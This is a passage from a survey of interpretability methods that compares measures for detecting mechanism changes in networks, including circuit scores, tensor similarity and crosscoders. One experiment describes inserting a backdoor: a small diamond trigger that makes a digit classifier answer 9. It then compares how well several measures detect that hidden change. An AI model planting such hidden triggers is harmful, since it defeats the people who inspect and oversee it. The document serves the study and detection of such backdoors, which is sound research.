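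The LLC estimates cover only fully trained networks, so they don't test whether an LLC curve would mark the change from ridge regression to the specialized solution within a single run. For networks that ended near the specialized solution, the estimate rose with *M* and exceeded the ridge network's estimate around the value of *M* where the temporary ridge phase begins. This fits the trade-off between loss and LLC described earlier. But the estimates unexpectedly leveled off above 32 tasks, which may mean that the networks only partly reached the specialized solution. The theory also predicts that the specialized solution should always replace ridge regression eventually, yet networks trained on enough tasks never left ridge regression.

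The formulas describe the networks' predictions, which a transformer might compute in several ways. The regression networks are therefore a good test of measures of function but an incomplete test of circuit methods.

### Networks built to carry a chosen program

A tool called Tracr compiles short programs into transformer weights, so the mechanism is known in advance. These networks are unlike trained ones because most of their weights and activations are zero. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) therefore provides more realistic transformers that were trained to implement known programs. It contains 86 of them, including one with a simplified circuit for the task about Mary and John.

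Their method replaces a component's activation with one from another input, makes the same replacement in the program, and trains the network to match the program's answer. Components outside the circuit may also influence the output, so the method replaces their activations too and penalizes any change in the answer. The 16 main networks passed both tests on every validation example.

Even in these networks, which components appear to matter depends on the kind of intervention. Some components outside the circuit affected the output when Gupta and colleagues set them to zero instead of replacing them with their average or with values from other inputs. The networks also have very small gradients, possibly because of how long they were trained, and a simple gradient-based method for finding circuits did poorly on them. A variant that uses gradients at several intermediate points did about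 as well as testing connections directly. A method can therefore fail on an artificial network for reasons that don't apply to a natural one.

Sun and Toneva used the same approach to build 100 networks for each of six programs, four that sort and two that count. All 600 reached at least 96% accuracy, so accuracy barely distinguishes them.

They then compared networks with a score called congruity. For each network, they altered components outside its circuit to make a variant that should still run the same program. They checked whether the network's activations were closer to those of its variant or to those of the other network, measuring closeness by how well a linear map turns one set of activations into the other. Congruity is 1 if the variant is closer only half the time and 0 if it is always closer.

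Congruity was high for networks running the same program. It averaged 0.43 among the four sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs, so it also reflects how similar two programs are. On the Mary and John task, average congruity was 0.73 among Pythia models, 0.92 among GPT-2 models, and 0.13 between the two families. This is consistent with earlier findings that the two families use different circuits.

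This is encouraging for comparing checkpoints, because a score that allows for linear maps shouldn't count coordinate drift as a new program. But the test networks are separate finished models, so they don't show what congruity would be halfway through a change. The score also requires knowing which components lie outside the circuit, and any mistake in identifying them would affect the result.

### Comparing functions from the weights alone

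Scores such as CKA compare networks on chosen inputs, so they can miss a change that matters only on other inputs. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, avoid choosing inputs with a measure called tensor similarity. It works for networks whose layers only add and multiply. In the simplest of these, each output is a sum of products of two inputs:

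*yₖ* = Σ *Aₖᵢⱼ* *xᵢ* *xⱼ*

Two networks can have different weights but compute the same function, for example if two matrices whose results are multiplied together swap places. The method removes such differences and computes a cosine similarity between the coefficients. With the weighting that Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues chose, this equals the similarity of the outputs over all normally distributed inputs:

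sim(*f*, *g*) = E[*f*(*x*)·*g*(*x*)] / √(E[‖*f*(*x*)‖²] · E[‖*g*(*x*)‖²])

Suppose the old network computes *x*₁*x*₂ and the new one computes *x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₃*x*₄. If *x*₃ is zero in every test example, their outputs on the test are identical. But for independent normal inputs with variance 1, their tensor similarity is 1/√2, or about 0.71.

In the first experiment, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues made a one-layer network forget a digit. They trained it on house numbers from street photographs, starting with the digits 0 to 4 and adding one digit per stage. After a control stage with all ten digits, they removed 9 from the training data and later put it back. Tensor similarity clearly separated the stages with and without 9, while CKA on the outputs and cosine similarity between the weights separated them much less.

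They could also compare only the part of the function that scores the digit 9. This part was similar in the stages before the network learned 9 and the stage where it had forgotten 9, and nearly unrelated to its form in the other stages. The control stage is useful because restarting the learning rate could itself have changed the network. But forgetting changes behavior, so this doesn't test whether the measure can detect when a network rebuilds its mechanism while its behavior stays the same.

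In the second experiment, a one-layer network learned addition modulo 113. It trained on 60% of the 12,769 possible pairs for 100,000 steps. The similarities between checkpoints formed three blocks, corresponding to the initial network, memorization and the final solution. The network kept reorganizing after it reached perfect accuracy on unseen pairs, and its frequencies settled only near the end of training. This experiment best matches the problem of tracking a mechanism that changes while the answers stay the same, though the loss was still falling.

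The third experiment inserted a backdoor, a hidden rule that only a particular trigger activates. In a new phase of training, 10% of the house-number images had a small black diamond in one corner and the label 9. Afterward, the network answered 9 for 96% of images with the diamond, while its accuracy on ordinary test images stayed at 81%.

To summarize each measure, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues took the average similarity among checkpoints from the same side of the change and subtracted the average similarity across it:

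| Measure | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on ordinary images | 0.09 |
| Outputs on images with the trigger | 0.62 |
| Cosine similarity of the weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, digit 9 only | 0.43 |

Comparing outputs on images with the trigger works best, but it requires knowing the trigger. Tensor similarity is only modestly better than comparing the weights until the comparison focuses on the digit 9. These figures also need a baseline, because splitting a run at an arbitrary point would also give some separation. In any network that changes gradually, checkpoints close together in training are more alike.

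The last experiment followed 101 checkpoints of a two-layer language model with 2.9 million parameters, trained on about 3.9 billion tokens of text from the Pile. Tensor similarity showed several distinct periods with sharp transitions, while the other measures, including similarity of activations and of outputs on text, distinguished only the earliest checkpoints from the rest. Nobody knows this model's true mechanism, so the more detailed result isn't necessarily more accurate.

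Tensor similarity can't detect a rebuild that leaves the network's function unchanged, because it equals 1 whenever two networks compute the same function up to a positive scale. It is therefore unaffected by coordinate drift, as it should be, but also by a function moving to new components. In the design above, it would detect a change from sorting to counting only if the two networks gave different outputs on inputs that aren't valid lists. The method also can't handle some operations that ordinary transformers use.

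### Altering a known circuit by a fixed amount

Another problem with circuit methods is that the score researchers use to choose a circuit may favor the wrong one. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested this by damaging known circuits by set amounts. They used ten of Gupta and colleagues' networks and four tasks with circuits worked out by hand. They replaced one component of each circuit, or between 5% and 75% of its components, with the same number from outside it.

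They judged each altered circuit by its behavior on unseen prompts, with values from other prompts on all connections outside the circuit. For the Mary and John task, the figures below show how often its answer matched the full model's. For the task of completing a later year, they show how often the year was valid. Each is an average over 30 altered circuits:

| Task | Original | One edge | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 75% |
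|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John (963 edges) | 99.0% | 99.0% | 94.7% | 87.0% | 66.2% | 53.0% | 47.7% |
| Later year (235 edges) | 99.7% | 99.3% | 95.7% | 93.4% | 78.5% | 55.7% | 53.7% |

Replacing one edge hardly affects behavior, so a behavioral test is unlikely to detect it, but larger changes are easy to see in these averages.

The usual score for choosing a circuit measures how closely its output probabilities match the full model's when the values outside the circuit are replaced. Geng and colleagues counted how often the altered circuit with worse behavior scored better. On the Mary and John task, this happened in 6.1% of pairs when the replacement values came from other prompts, 24.7% when they were averages, and 19.5% when they were zeros. On the year task, the rates were 4.4%, 6.2%, and 53.4%, respectively.

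On the year task with zeros, the score ranked the altered circuit above the better original in 26 of 30 cases when half of the edges were wrong, and in 20 of 30 when three quarters were. Two other common scores, based on logits and probabilities, often did the same.

The problem also affects circuits found by automated methods. On the four tasks in ordinary trained models, the score misranked between 13.2% and 24.4% of pairs of circuits found by the same method, even when the replacement values came from other prompts. A team that keeps the top-scoring circuit at each checkpoint could therefore replace a better description of a mechanism with a worse one and wrongly conclude that the model had rebuilt the mechanism.

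Geng and colleagues suggest that the replacement values disturb the components inside the circuit, which normally receive signals from the rest of the network. For each of 100 misranked pairs, they tried restoring up to 50 different sets of the original signals outside the circuits. In 96 pairs, they found a set that corrected the ranking on both the prompts used in the search and new ones. This supports their explanation, but because they tried so many sets, it would help to know how often the same search can overturn a correct ranking.

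The experiment changes descriptions of a network but leaves the network unchanged, so it tests the measuring tool but not whether the tool can detect a mechanism that training has rebuilt. "Worse" also refers only to behavior, and a circuit could give the same answers as the full model without being the circuit the model uses.

### Few direct tests of probes, autoencoders and crosscoders

Few studies score these methods against a known change during training, and the closest tests each lack part of the design. For example, Kassem and colleagues compare two identical models, so their test checks for false differences only when there is neither drift nor a rebuild.

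*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) comes closer with two artificial models whose activations are sums of known concept vectors. The models have 2,048 concepts between them, and 102 of these exist in only one model. The second model's vectors also pass through a random affine map, so a crosscoder has to find real differences despite a change of coordinates.

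They compared standard crosscoders with a design that reserves some features for each model. The reserved features recovered more of the concepts found in only one model, but usually also produced more false positives. Some of these were shared concepts that the crosscoder assigned to one model, and others matched no real concept. All the designs learned the shared concepts first, so stopping a crosscoder's training early could hide real differences. However, the test has two fixed endpoints with no training path between them.

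*Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) describes a toy network that stores known features as vectors and learns five tasks in turn. Because the features are known, researchers can compute at each stage whether an old feature has become weaker, overlaps more with others, or no longer matches the readout that used it. Old features were largely protected when the tasks used separate features. Forgetting was worst when old features stayed active but were irrelevant to the new task, which made them weaker and increased their overlap.

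Masip and colleagues used crosscoders only on a vision transformer, whose true features are unknown. As the model learned new tasks, the decoders for features important to old tasks shrank. They built a new readout from the current decoders to test whether the old information was intact but misread. The new readout restored accuracy on the first task but barely helped on the others, which suggests that most of the features had weakened. Running a crosscoder on the toy network too would show whether it can distinguish weakened features from misread ones, since crosscoders can shrink decoders even when the features have not weakened.

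Most tests of sparse autoencoders against known answers use fixed models. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, scored autoencoders on models trained on chess and Othello games, where a program can check a property such as "there is a knight on f3". *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) used artificial activations with about 16,000 known features. It found that one standard score got worse the longer an autoencoder trained, and that another could be negatively correlated with true quality. If these scores are unreliable at one checkpoint, changes in them across training are hard to trust.

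Laubrock's experiment with authorship labels is one of the closest approximations to a test of probes on a natural language model with a known mechanism, but the behavior also changed, and the exact new computation was unknown.

Success on the artificial networks may not carry over to large language models, where the same components serve many tasks. Each of Gupta and colleagues' networks performs only one task and has too few features for a useful test of sparse autoencoders. They argue that failure is more informative, because a method that can't find a circuit in such a simple network won't find one in a large model. This is a reasonable starting point, but their small gradients show why researchers should check the cause of a failure before discarding a method.
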